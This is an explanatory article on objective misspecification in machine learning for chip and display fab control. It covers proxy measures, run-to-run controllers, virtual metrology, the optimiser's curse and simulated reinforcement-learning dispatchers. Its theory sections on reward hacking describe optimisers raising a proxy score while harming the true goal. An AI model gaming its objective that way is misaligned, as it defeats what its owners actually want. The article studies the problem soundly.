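# Objective misspecification in machine learning for factory process control

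## How chip and display factories are controlled, and what learning systems are asked to optimise

Chip factories build integrated circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and display factories build screens on sheets of glass. Both kinds of factory are called fabs. Fabs routinely use machine learning to adjust machine settings, estimate measurements that nobody has taken, find defects, and choose which batch a machine should process next. Each of these systems optimises a number that stands in for what the factory's owners want, which is to make good products, deliver them on time, and have them keep working after they are sold.

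Objective misspecification is a gap between what a system optimises and what its owners want. The number it optimises in place of the outcome they want is called a proxy measure. A system games the proxy measure when it raises that number in a way that does not help, or even harms, the wanted outcome; the word implies no intent. A related problem is silent failure, where a system's output is wrong but no alarm sounds because the figures people watch still look normal. In the public evidence, the clearest effects of badly chosen objectives come from simulated factories, while data from real production mostly show models losing accuracy. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of gaming in an operating chip or display plant.

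### One lot, from recipe to customer

Wafers travel through a fab in groups called lots. A lot is typically 25 wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a literature review by Jones and Abbas. The largest wafers, 300 mm across, can each hold hundreds of chips. One machine, or "tool", adds a layer of material, another prints a pattern, and others etch, polish or clean. The lot goes through the same tools repeatedly, with different materials and patterns. An advanced process can take 1,000 steps or more. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 article by Yinug for the Semiconductor Industry Association, gives a maximum of 1,400. At every step the tool follows a recipe, which is its settings for that step, such as time, power, pressure and gas flow.

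Sensors inside the tool record its temperatures, pressures and flows, but learning about the wafer itself requires metrology, the physical measurement of properties such as layer thickness and line width. Metrology is slow and expensive, so fabs measure only a sample of wafers. A unit built into the tool might measure one wafer in every four to six, while a stand-alone unit measures a few wafers from a lot after the lot has queued for it. The measured spot is often outside the chips. According to IBM Research (2024), space on the wafer is so valuable that measurement targets have to fit into the scribe lines, strips 50 to 100 micrometres wide between the chips. Its engineers would rather measure inside the chip whenever they can.

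Engineers use inspection tools to look for particles, scratches and broken patterns. They also run electrical tests on a layer of wiring or another structure once it is complete. The last stages in STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor value chain* are typical: testing the chips on the wafer, packaging them and testing them again. Yield is the share of chips that are good, but a fab can count only reported yield, the share that pass. A chip that passes may still fail in a car two years later.

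Evidence about the lot therefore arrives in stages. *On the interaction between measurement strategy and control performance in semiconductor manufacturing* (Su, Yu and Ogunnaike, 2008) gives typical times for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it describes | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sensors | Conditions in the tool | Seconds or less |
| Metrology built into the tool | Thickness, line width and similar, on some wafers | 5–10 minutes |
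| Stand-alone metrology | The same, on a few wafers per lot | Hours to a day |
| Electrical test of a finished layer | Whether the devices behave correctly | Days to a week |
| Yield | Share of acceptable chips on the wafer | Almost a month |

The time in the last row is too short for a modern chip. Yinug gives an average of about 12 weeks in the fab, 14 to 20 for advanced processes, and up to six more for packaging and test. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor device manufacturing process challenges and opportunities* gives up to 16–18 weeks in the fab and then 8–10 for packaging and test. According to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025), the Japanese start-up Rapidus puts the typical production time for the newest generation of chips at 120 days and promises to do it in 50. An engineer who changes a recipe early in the flow may therefore wait three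 to six months for the final test to show whether the change helped. Results from use in the field take even longer. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, analyses parts returned from the field to meet its automotive customers' limits on defective parts per million.

Good and Qin observed in *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay* that a fab can rarely measure a product before the next operations on it begin. Su and colleagues described the ideal response as a cascade, in which engineers use the electrical properties they want to set a target for thickness or line width, then derive the tool's recipe from that target. Slow measurements correct the target, and fast ones correct the recipe. This design is sensible and probably the only workable one, but it means that every fast control loop in the fab relies on a proxy for something that takes longer to measure.

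Display production repeats the same kinds of step as chip production, though the waiting times in the table apply only to chips. The largest glass sheets measure about three metres on a side and yield only a handful of television panels, so one bad spot can ruin a much larger share of the output than it would on a wafer. Some display defects also depend on the viewer, such as mura (Japanese for unevenness), a faint patch or band of uneven brightness or colour on a lit screen. It has low contrast and no sharp edge, every pixel in it may work, and it counts as a defect only if a person would notice it. A mura detector therefore has to learn from human judgements, or from a formula that approximates them, whereas a thickness model can learn from gauge measurements.

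### Four jobs for learning systems

TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it applies machine learning, neural networks and computer vision to tasks including process control, virtual metrology and wafer defect inspection, and that it has built AI into its dispatching system. This is good evidence that real fabs use such systems, but the company gives no figures for how often they err.

Run-to-run control adjusts a recipe between runs, using the results of earlier runs. Fabs need it because of drift: a polishing pad wears out, or material builds up on the walls of a deposition chamber, and the same settings gradually give a different wafer. The most common controller is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a deposition step follows the straight line thickness = a + b × time, with b = 2 nanometres per second and a target of 100 nanometres. The controller keeps an estimate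 of the offset a and updates it after each measurement:

new estimate of a = λ × (measured thickness − b × time) + (1 − λ) × old estimate

next time = (target − new estimate of a) / b

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With the estimate at zero, the recipe time is 50 seconds. If the tool then shifts so that layers come out 3 nanometres too thin, the next measurement is 97, and with λ = 0.3 this moves the estimate to −0.9 and the recipe time to 50.45 seconds. The next two layers come out at 97.9 and about 98.5, as the error shrinks by 30% each run. The estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average, so engineers call this an EWMA controller. Few people today would call it machine learning, but newer systems use the same logic with a learned model in place of the straight line.

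Late measurements complicate control. Su and colleagues showed that their effect depends on how many *measured* runs a result lags behind, which is the measurement delay divided by the sampling interval, rounded up. In one of their examples, a lot has 25 wafers, results arrive three wafers late, and an engineer measures wafers 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25, with extra checks early on because the process seems less steady there. The lag is then sometimes one measured wafer and sometimes two, so the engineer has to tune the controller cautiously to suit the worse case. The extra early checks therefore make control worse than measuring every fourth wafer, which keeps the lag at one throughout.

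Most process steps have more than one result worth controlling. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the results' squared distances from their targets, and someone has to choose the weights. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabs Begin Ramping Up Machine Learning*, Jon Herlocker, chief executive of the software company Tignis, described engineers trading process quality against energy use, chemical consumption and emissions. He said that training a model does not settle which of these matters more, so engineers have to be involved.

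Virtual metrology uses a tool's sensor data to predict measurements that nobody made. Engineers take the wafers that went through metrology, pair each measured thickness with the sensor record of its run, and train a model to minimise the prediction error. The model can then estimate the thickness of every wafer without waiting for metrology. One study in Jones and Abbas's review used 151 sensors on seven STMicroelectronics machines and more than 2,000 wafers. Other process industries, such as oil refining and steelmaking, call this a soft sensor. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judged it the most mature application of machine learning in those industries, but cautioned that a model built purely from data may not hold far outside its training conditions.

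A defect detector sorts images of wafers or panels into good and bad, or by type of defect. It learns from images that people have labelled. A common measure of its performance is accuracy, the share of images on which its output matches the label. Accuracy gives equal weight to two very different errors, escapes (defective items that pass inspection) and false rejects (good items that fail it, also called overkill). When defects are rare, a detector that passes every item has high accuracy.

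Dispatching means deciding which lot goes next to which tool. TSMC says its AI dispatching aims to maximise the production performance of its equipment, but gives no formula. Tool utilisation is a natural thing to maximise because idle tools are expensive, but a tool can be busy all day with lots that no customer needs yet, or because a long queue stands in front of it. Waiting can also spoil wafers. Jones and Abbas note that some successive steps have a minimum or maximum time between them to protect quality. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) lists these waits among the industry's difficult challenges through 2028. It also lists using yield predictions to optimise factory operations, which suggests that many dispatching systems still leave yield out.

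Researchers often try reinforcement learning for dispatching. A reinforcement-learning system, or agent, learns by trial and error. At each decision it receives a description of the situation, called the state (which lots are waiting, which tools are free, what is due), and outputs an action, such as sending a certain lot to a certain etcher. A programmer's formula then converts what happened into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. What happens in the factory affects training only through this sum, so if the formula rewards busy tools and leaves out due dates, lateness matters only where it happens to change how busy the tools are. Early trials mostly go badly and would disrupt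 a working fab too much, so researchers generally train these agents in a simulated factory.

| Job | Quantity optimised | What it stands for | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run control | Distance of measured or predicted thickness, line width etc. from target | Chips that work | Properties nobody measures at that step; spots away from the measurement target; costs with no weight in the formula |
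| Virtual metrology | Error of predicted thickness on wafers that went through metrology | Real thickness of every wafer | Wafers unlike the sampled ones; changes in the tool after training |
| Defect detection | Classification accuracy on labelled images | Product quality | The different costs of escapes and false rejects; defect types missing from the labels; faults that appear only in use |
| Dispatching | Tool utilisation, or lots finished per day | Output of good product, on time | Due dates; limits on waiting between steps; yield |

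Even yield, the obvious objective for a fab, is ambiguous. Jones and Abbas point out that a factory making 100,000 good chips a day has a higher yield over time than one making 80,000, even if it throws away a much larger share of each wafer. A process controller tries to raise the share of good chips on each wafer, while a dispatcher tries to raise the number made per day, and improving one can reduce the other.

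Researchers mostly report only the quantity they optimised. Of the 20 results that Jones and Abbas tabulate, one is a change in yield, a 27.2% improvement at final test. Most of the others are prediction errors, detection rates and similar scores. These scores may well track what manufacturers want, but researchers seldom check whether they do.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

When one of these systems does badly, at least four different things could be wrong, and they call for different repairs.

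The objective may be wrong, and only this fault is misspecification in the strict sense. For example, a dispatching system that maximises tool utilisation may succeed in raising it while orders ship late. Better sensors would not help, because the utilisation figure is accurate and the system has done what its formula rewards.

The objective can also be right while the measurement is wrong. For example, the owners may want a layer 100 nanometres thick and the controller's target may be 100, but the gauge reads 3 nanometres too high. Even if the gauge is accurate, the layer may be thicker at the test spot in the scribe line than on the chips beside it.

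A model trained on good data may also drift. It predicts well until the fab replaces a part in the tool or changes a chemical supplier, and the old relation between sensor readings and thickness no longer holds. In the same Semiconductor Engineering article as Herlocker, Jeff David of the software company PDF Solutions listed detecting such shifts among the things people struggle with when they put a model into production.

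Finally, the optimiser may not be good enough. Jones and Abbas describe a reinforcement-learning scheduler that handled normal, urgent and super-urgent wafers on a simulated-factory dataset and failed to beat a standard scheduling process. That result alone is no reason to blame the reward. The same is true of the instability that Good and Qin studied, in which a controller swings back and forth because its measurements come late and its process model is inaccurate. Anjaneya Thakar of the design-software company Synopsys described a less obvious case to Semiconductor Engineering, in which a model with little data can end up optimising around the wrong point and an expert who has seen the problem before can quickly guide it back.

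If the owners would still be unhappy with a system that measured and optimised its quantity perfectly, the objective is wrong. If they would be content, the problem is in the measurement, the model or the optimiser. A stronger optimiser would fix the poor scheduler, but it would not fix the late orders and might make them later.

A wrong objective and a wrong measurement can be hard to tell apart, because thickness is itself a stand-in for electrical behaviour. If the layer really is 100 nanometres thick and the chip still fails, a process engineer may call thickness an incomplete measurement of a good chip, while a product manager may say that the fab optimised the wrong thing. Both are describing the same fault from different levels of the cascade. The practical convention is to treat the quantity in the system's formula as its objective and to judge that quantity.

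Wrong measurements and drifted models still matter here because a controller may act on them. For example, a virtual metrology model might drift until it reads 3 nanometres too high. While its predictions are only stored in a database, the records are wrong but the wafers are unaffected. Once the deposition controller uses those predictions, it shortens the deposition until the predicted thickness is 100 nanometres, at which point the true thickness is 97. In general, if the prediction equals the true thickness plus an error e, and the controller brings the prediction to the target T, the true thickness settles at T − e. A controller with perfect measurements would make the same wafers if its owner had mistakenly set the target to 97. The chart of predicted thickness shows a process exactly on target, so nobody notices the error until someone measures a wafer directly or the electrical tests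 come back.

It is hard to tell from published work how many fabs have closed the loop in this way. In 2008, Su and colleagues proposed feeding predicted measurements to controllers. Jones and Abbas reviewed newer AI research and found models that detect a problem, such as a failed ion beam setup, but do not correct it. They recommend closed-loop control as the next step.

A constant error does less harm than one that varies from recipe to recipe. If the error varies, a system that compares recipes by their predicted results will tend to choose those that the error makes look better than they are. The more recipes it compares, the larger that error is likely to be.

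## What theory predicts when a system optimises a stand-in measure

Theorists have worked out what happens in three situations where a system optimises a stand-in for what people want. In the first, the system picks recipes by their predicted results. In the second, the objective leaves out something that matters. In the third, a controller keeps correcting a process using readings from a faulty gauge. The results are mathematical, so they apply to a fab only as far as their assumptions hold there, and they are not evidence that any fab has had these problems.

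### Leaving something out of the objective

Economists first encountered this problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a factory pays workers by the piece. If output is easy to count but quality is not, workers may make more items but worse ones. If monitoring keeps quality up, they may neglect the shared machines instead.

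In their model the worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α on measured performance. Suppose the tasks are output, which the employer measures with some error, and care of the machine, which nobody measures. The best bonus rate for output is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more output, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets when the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

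C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the same effort. The bonus should then be smaller than the value of output alone would justify, because producing each extra item reduces care. If care is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative bonus. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus for output than if care did not exist. Leaving something out of the objective is therefore harmless, or even helpful, when it improves along with what is measured. For example, a dispatcher rewarded for moving lots through quickly will probably also shorten the waits that spoil wafers, but one rewarded for keeping tools busy may well lengthen those waits, since a long queue keeps a tool busy.

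Holmstrom and Milgrom also found cases where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract pays a fixed sum. This assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work willingly and divide it as the owner asks. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such willingness, and without a reward it learns nothing. Another of the economists' remedies applies better to these agents. If an employer cannot measure a task, it can restrict what else the worker is free to do. The equivalent in a fab is a hard limit on the recipe settings.

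*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying reward functions as closely related to this employer's problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that problem for a machine. The world in the model has several attributes, and people want more of each, but a constraint such as limited time or material prevents all of them from rising together. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

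Optimising a stand-in measure typically helps at first and then does harm, as a small example shows. Suppose a polishing step has throughput a and wafer evenness q, both scored from zero upwards, and they compete so that a² + q² can be at most 100. The fab wants to maximise their sum. At the start a is 4 and q is 8, for a total of 12. A system that maximises throughput alone can first raise a to 6 without reducing q, which lifts the total to 14. After that, any further gain in throughput reduces evenness. The total rises slightly to 14.1, where a and q are equal, and an engineer who checked by this point would find that the system was helping. The total then falls to 10, with a at 10 and q at 0, which is lower than before the fab switched the system on.

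Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which this always happens and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, because each further unit of an attribute is worth less compared with what it uses up. A fab can do something about the second condition. If engineers limit the polishing recipe so that evenness cannot drop below 6, the system stops at a throughput of 8 and a total of 14, and the incomplete objective does no harm.

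The same paper shows that a person can also keep such a machine useful by repeatedly revising its objective to reward whatever matters most at the time. For this to work, the machine must not waste resources, must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and must leave the person able to see the full state. The last requirement is hard to meet in a chip fab because final test results lag by three to six months, and a controller that changes the recipe at every run can change it a lot between informed reviews.

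An obvious response to a missing term is to add one, for example by rewarding an agent for steps towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how this can backfire. In its central example, the final goal gives a large reward M, but an agent that collects it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also rewards being at an intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays there, earning M/20 per step, and never reaches the final goal. The example is extreme, with a very large M and a very slow return to the start, but a dispatching reward that gave a small amount for every hour a production lot was ready for its last step would encourage waiting in the same way.

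In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally which proxies are safe no matter how the optimiser searches. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another policy that is really better. They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on it is really worse. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, an objective can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single thing it includes, so several omissions can make it hackable even if each looks negligible.

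Their main theorem shows that when the optimiser can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. Suppose three dispatching rules have true values of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0, so both scales rank them in the same order. Now add a policy that tosses a coin between the best rule and the worst, which averages 1.5 on both scales. The coin toss scores higher than the middle rule on the proxy (1.5 against 1), but its true value is lower (1.5 against 2). Mixing adds policies with values between those of the original rules, so a difference in the relative spacing of the two scales becomes a difference in ranking.

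The theorem does not apply when the optimiser chooses from a finite list. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case at least one imperfect but safe proxy always exists. This result covers a fab that lets software choose among 20 approved recipes, but the proxy the fab uses is not guaranteed to be a safe one.

The bleak result is less worrying than it first seems. The theorem establishes that a bad step exists, but the paper that proves it stresses that an optimiser is far from guaranteed to take that step. In the example above, an optimiser looking for a high proxy score would skip the coin toss and choose the highest-scoring rule, which is also the truly best one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what an engineer would want to know. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward under the policy already in use. Reward hacking occurs when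 a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than that existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and calls it less strict than the older one. A fab's natural starting policy is the controller it runs today. If throughput and total value rise together under that controller, the polishing example counts as hacking, because total value falls from 12 to 10.

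### Choosing by a prediction that contains errors

Even an objective that includes everything that matters can mislead if the system has only estimates of it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described how someone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one will, on average, get a result below that estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

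modsimopt's *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Compare the recipe the system chose with the recipe that is truly best. The chosen one has the higher estimate, or at least an equal one, or the system would not have chosen it. Its true value is no higher than that of the best. So its estimate overshoots the truth by at least as much as the best recipe's estimate does. The identity of the best recipe does not depend on the estimates, so its own overshoot averages zero. The overshoot of the chosen recipe must therefore average zero or more, and it is more than zero whenever the system can choose wrongly.

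Suppose a model predicts the yield of candidate recipes. The true yields are normally distributed around the average recipe with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the prediction errors are independent of them and normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the recipe with the highest prediction has a predicted advantage of about 3.55 points. True yield and error contribute equally to the variation in predictions, so on average half of any predicted advantage is real, which is about 1.77 points here. With 10 candidates, the predicted advantage is about 2.18 points and the real advantage is about 1.09.

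Comparing more recipes increases the disappointment from 1.09 to 1.77 points, but the fab still gets a better recipe. True quality keeps rising because, on average, half of any predicted advantage is real, however large the advantage is. In general, the real share is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. As long as this share is the same for every recipe, the recipe with the highest prediction still has the highest expected quality, and only the forecast needs correcting.

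That favourable result depends on the distribution of the errors. It can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose everything is as before, except that for one recipe in 100, perhaps because of a faulty sensor record, the model's error has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Recipes compared | Predicted gain, normal errors | Real gain | Predicted gain, 1% bad predictions | Real gain |
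|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 15 | 0.2 |

A set of ten recipes seldom includes one with a bad prediction, but a set of a thousand includes about ten. The search nearly always selects one of those, although barely 1% of its predicted advantage is real. The recipe chosen from a thousand therefore has a much higher predicted yield than the one chosen from ten, but performs much worse. Most engineers would be suspicious of a predicted gain of 15 points of yield, and a single test lot would reveal the error, but smaller errors of the same kind would be harder to spot.

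Errors can also grow as recipes move away from past data, as expected of a model trained only on recipes the fab has already run. Suppose a recipe close to past practice has a predicted advantage of 2 points with an error of 1, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted advantage of 4 with an error of 3. By the formula for the real share, the familiar recipe is worth about 1 point on average and the unfamiliar one 0.4. A system that ranks recipes by raw predictions picks the unfamiliar one, and does worse still if past engineers avoided those settings because they worked badly. A good correlation between prediction and yield on last year's lots gives little assurance about unfamiliar recipes, because those lots were made with recipes already in use.

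The optimiser's curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 1. The figures they first published were too low, and their *Correction to* that paper (2007) gives the correct ones. If the three options are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At 3 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. A process that engineers have tuned for years is probably near the high end of this range, because the remaining candidates are almost equally good and most of the difference between their predictions is error.

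The standard remedy is shrinkage, which means multiplying each predicted advantage by the share that is likely to be real. When all errors are alike, this halves every prediction in the example and leaves the winner unchanged. When they differ, it can change the winner, and in the comparison above it would select the familiar recipe. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced the bias better than existing methods on real data at Meta, so shrinkage works in practice, though this has not yet been shown in fabs. As modsimopt points out, shrinkage requires knowing how much true quality varies, and anyone who overestimates that variation will shrink too little. Choosing the winner with one set of estimates and judging it with a second, independent set avoids this problem. For a fab, that could mean running the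 chosen recipe again and judging it only by the new measurement.

### Correcting a process through a faulty gauge

A controller can miss its target simply because the one reading it controls is wrong, even without a search or an incomplete objective. In the earlier deposition example, a constant error e in the reading left the film at the target minus e. A drifting gauge has a worse effect, which takes a little algebra to follow from run to run.

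The controller is the EWMA controller from that example, whose estimate of the offset favours recent runs: with λ = 0.3 the latest run has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, then 0.147 and so on. Let m be a reading, u the process time and b the gain in nanometres per second. In the form that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) use in *A survey of run-to-run control for batch processes*, apart from the numbering of the runs, the estimate a after run k is

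aₖ = λ(mₖ − buₖ) + (1 − λ)aₖ₋₁

and the next process time is uₖ₊₁ = (T − aₖ)/b, where T is the target. The controller set the time for run k in the same way, so buₖ = T − aₖ₋₁. Putting this into the first equation gives aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + λ(mₖ − T), and therefore

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − λ(mₖ − T)/b

In simplified form, the controller corrects a fraction λ of the gap between the last reading and the target. The equation does not include the true thickness.

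Suppose the target is 100 nanometres, the gain is 1 nanometre per second and the weight is 0.3. The tool is perfectly steady, but the gauge's reading creeps up by 0.2 nanometres a run. Each correction removes 30% of the charted gap between the reading and the target, and the creep adds 0.2 nanometres, so the gap after k runs is (0.2/0.3) × (1 − 0.7ᵏ). The gap is 0.2 nanometres after the first run and 0.34 after the second, and it levels off at about 0.67.

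| Run | Gauge error (nm) | Chart reading (nm) | True film (nm) | Change in process time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 100.6 | 99.6 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 100.6 | 98.6 | −1.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 100.7 | 96.7 | −3.3 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 100.7 | 92.7 | −7.3 |

If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 1 nanometre and the chart's alarm limits are at the usual three standard deviations, a shift of 0.7 nanometres will rarely set off an alarm. Meanwhile, the film keeps getting thinner for as long as the gauge drifts. The fault is visible in the controller's adjustments, which shorten the process time by 0.2 seconds every run for no obvious reason. This is a reason to monitor those adjustments as well as the measurement.

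The controller's data cannot show whether the gauge or the tool is drifting. Suppose the gauge were accurate and the tool deposited 0.2 nanometres more each run. The chart would again read 100.7 after 20 runs and the process time would again have fallen by 3.3 seconds, but the film would actually be 100.7 nanometres thick and the controller would have worked well. Telling the two cases apart requires a measurement from another source, such as a second gauge, a reference wafer or the electrical test.

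A better controller makes this fault harder to see. Liu and colleagues describe a version with two weighted averages, one for the offset and one for its trend, which can completely remove the effect of a steady drift if engineers choose the weights well. With the creeping gauge, this version would bring the chart back to exactly 100, but after 20 runs the film would be off by the full 4 nanometres rather than 3.3.

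All this assumes that nobody recalibrates the gauge. If a fab checked it against a standard every ten runs, the film would never be much more than 1.4 nanometres off target. Calibration is harder when the gauge is a virtual metrology model that drifts.

### Correcting noise

A controller can also make output worse even when its gauge is perfect. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that adjusting a stable process to make up for a bad or unusually good result will make its output worse. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* (Henderson, 2001) traces the concern to a Western Electric plant whose managers had noticed that adjustments often made matters worse and approached Walter Shewhart, who went on to develop the control chart.

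Deming demonstrated the point with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target, notes where each one stops, and tries rules for moving the funnel before the next drop. One natural rule is to move it by the full size of the last error in the opposite direction. If the errors are pure chance, this scatters the marbles more widely than leaving the funnel alone.

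The run-to-run controller follows a gentler version of that rule, and its cost is easy to work out. Let w be the distance of the current setting from the right one, and let each run add fresh noise with variance σ². The controller corrects a fraction λ of w plus the noise, so the next w is (1 − λ)w − λ × noise. Once things have settled, the variance V of w satisfies V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ², which gives V = λσ²/(2 − λ). Adding the noise of the current run makes the total variance of the film

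2σ²/(2 − λ)

The variance is 18% higher than with no control when λ = 0.3, and twice as high when λ = 1, which is full correction. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* also gives a doubling for full correction.

In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) accepted the arithmetic but disputed its relevance, because processes that vary purely by chance are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Chip tools drift too. Suppose a tool drifts by 0.2 nanometres a run and has noise with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre. A controller with weight λ lags behind the drift, which adds (0.2/λ)² to the average squared error. The total is 5.1 for λ = 0.1, 1.6 for 0.3, 1.5 for 0.5 and 2.0 for full correction. Without control, the error grows indefinitely. Deming's warning is therefore a reason to leave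 a steady tool alone and to choose a moderate weight for a drifting one.

### What one learning controller minimises

Li, Du and Jiang (2021) give a concrete example of such an objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Process Control with Application in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They built reinforcement-learning controllers for polishing and etching and tested them entirely in simulation. The controller must minimise the sum, over all periods of a run, of (yₜ − y*)², where yₜ is the output in period t and y* is its target.

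The simulated polisher has four settings and two outputs: the removal rate, with a target of 1,700, and the non-uniformity of the wafer, with a target of 150. The objective is the unweighted sum of the two squared errors. After learning from 30 simulated runs, the controller had a mean squared error of 671, against 1,671 for a method that estimated the process first and optimised afterwards. The noise in the simulation has a variance of 665.64 for the removal rate and 5.29 for the non-uniformity. No controller can get below their sum, about 671, so this one had almost no room to improve on this objective.

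It is less clear that a fab would want exactly this. Lower non-uniformity is normally better, but here it has a target of 150, so the objective penalises a wafer with a non-uniformity of 100 as much as one with 200. The simulated process is linear, with more settings than outputs and no limits on the settings. It could therefore hold the removal rate at 1,700 while making more even wafers, but the objective would steer non-uniformity back to 150. Li and colleagues reused the simulation parameters from earlier work so that they could compare their controller fairly with an older one. Using a target would be harmless if it were already better than the process could achieve. Their nonlinear polishing example also sets a target of 400 for the within-wafer standard deviation.

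Because the errors are added without weights, noise in the removal rate makes up about 99% of the remaining total error. If the non-uniformity were 5 units off target, more than twice its own noise, the total would rise by less than 4%, and someone watching only the total might not notice.

The formula also has no penalty for changing the recipe, so it favours even a large, abrupt change if that brings the output closer to target. By contrast, one controller in the survey by Liu and colleagues has an objective that weights each output separately and penalises the squared change from the previous recipe. Li and colleagues' results cannot show whether such a penalty would have helped, because they report only the objective value that the controller minimised and the outputs used to calculate it. Their simulations also could not have revealed the effect of a drifting gauge, however long they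 ran, because the simulated controller receives the true output of the process.

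## Simulated factories: how scheduling agents responded to their rewards

Some researchers have trained the same dispatching agent on several rewards and published how its behaviour changed. Their comparisons are the closest thing in the public record to a controlled test of a badly chosen objective in a fab. They all used simulated factories, some built from real production data, so none of the losses described below involved real wafers.

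### Rewarding busy machines or short waits

In *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning*, Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) simulated one work centre of a wafer fab. The work centre has eight machines, three places where lots arrive and leave, and a transporter that carries one lot at a time. Each lot needs one machine and then leaves. Machines break down at random, and their input and output buffers hold only a few lots. The agent chooses each of the transporter's trips, which either bring a lot to a machine or take a finished lot away.

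The researchers ran two scenarios. In one, the transporter is slow and the buffers are small, so transport limits output. In the other, the transporter is fast and the buffers are large, so the machines limit output. They compared two main rewards, which the agent receives after each permitted trip:

utilisation reward = e^(U/1.5) − 1

waiting reward = e^(−0.1W) − 0.5

U is the machines' average utilisation, and W is the lot's waiting time on that trip, scaled because lots on their way out have normally waited longer.

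With slow transport, agents did better on the measure they were rewarded for and worse on the other. Agents whose only input was a list of possible trips reached 76.5% utilisation and an average wait of 102.0 time units when rewarded for utilisation, and 54.7% and 80.2 when rewarded for short waits. A rule that involves no learning, under which the transporter always fetches the longest-waiting lot, kept the machines 69.0% busy with an average wait of 81.8. Compared with this rule, the agents rewarded for short waits made a poor trade-off, since their average wait was only 2% shorter and their utilisation was 14 points lower.

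Kuhnle and colleagues then gave the agents more information, such as machine failures, buffer space and remaining processing times. They also multiplied the reward by one weight for trips that bring a lot in and another for trips that take a lot out. The results with slow transport were:

| Reward | Weight on bringing in / taking out | Utilisation | Average wait | Lots in the work centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
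| Utilisation | 0.25 / 0.75 | 77.1% | 69.4 | 4.8 |
| Utilisation | 0.5 / 0.5 | 82.0% | 88.1 | 11.2 |
| Utilisation | 0.75 / 0.25 | 78.1% | 120.7 | 19.7 |
| Short waits | 0.25 / 0.75 | 51.5% | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| Short waits | 0.5 / 0.5 | 53.7% | 80.0 | 7.7 |
| Short waits | 0.75 / 0.25 | 58.3% | 157.7 | 20.8 |

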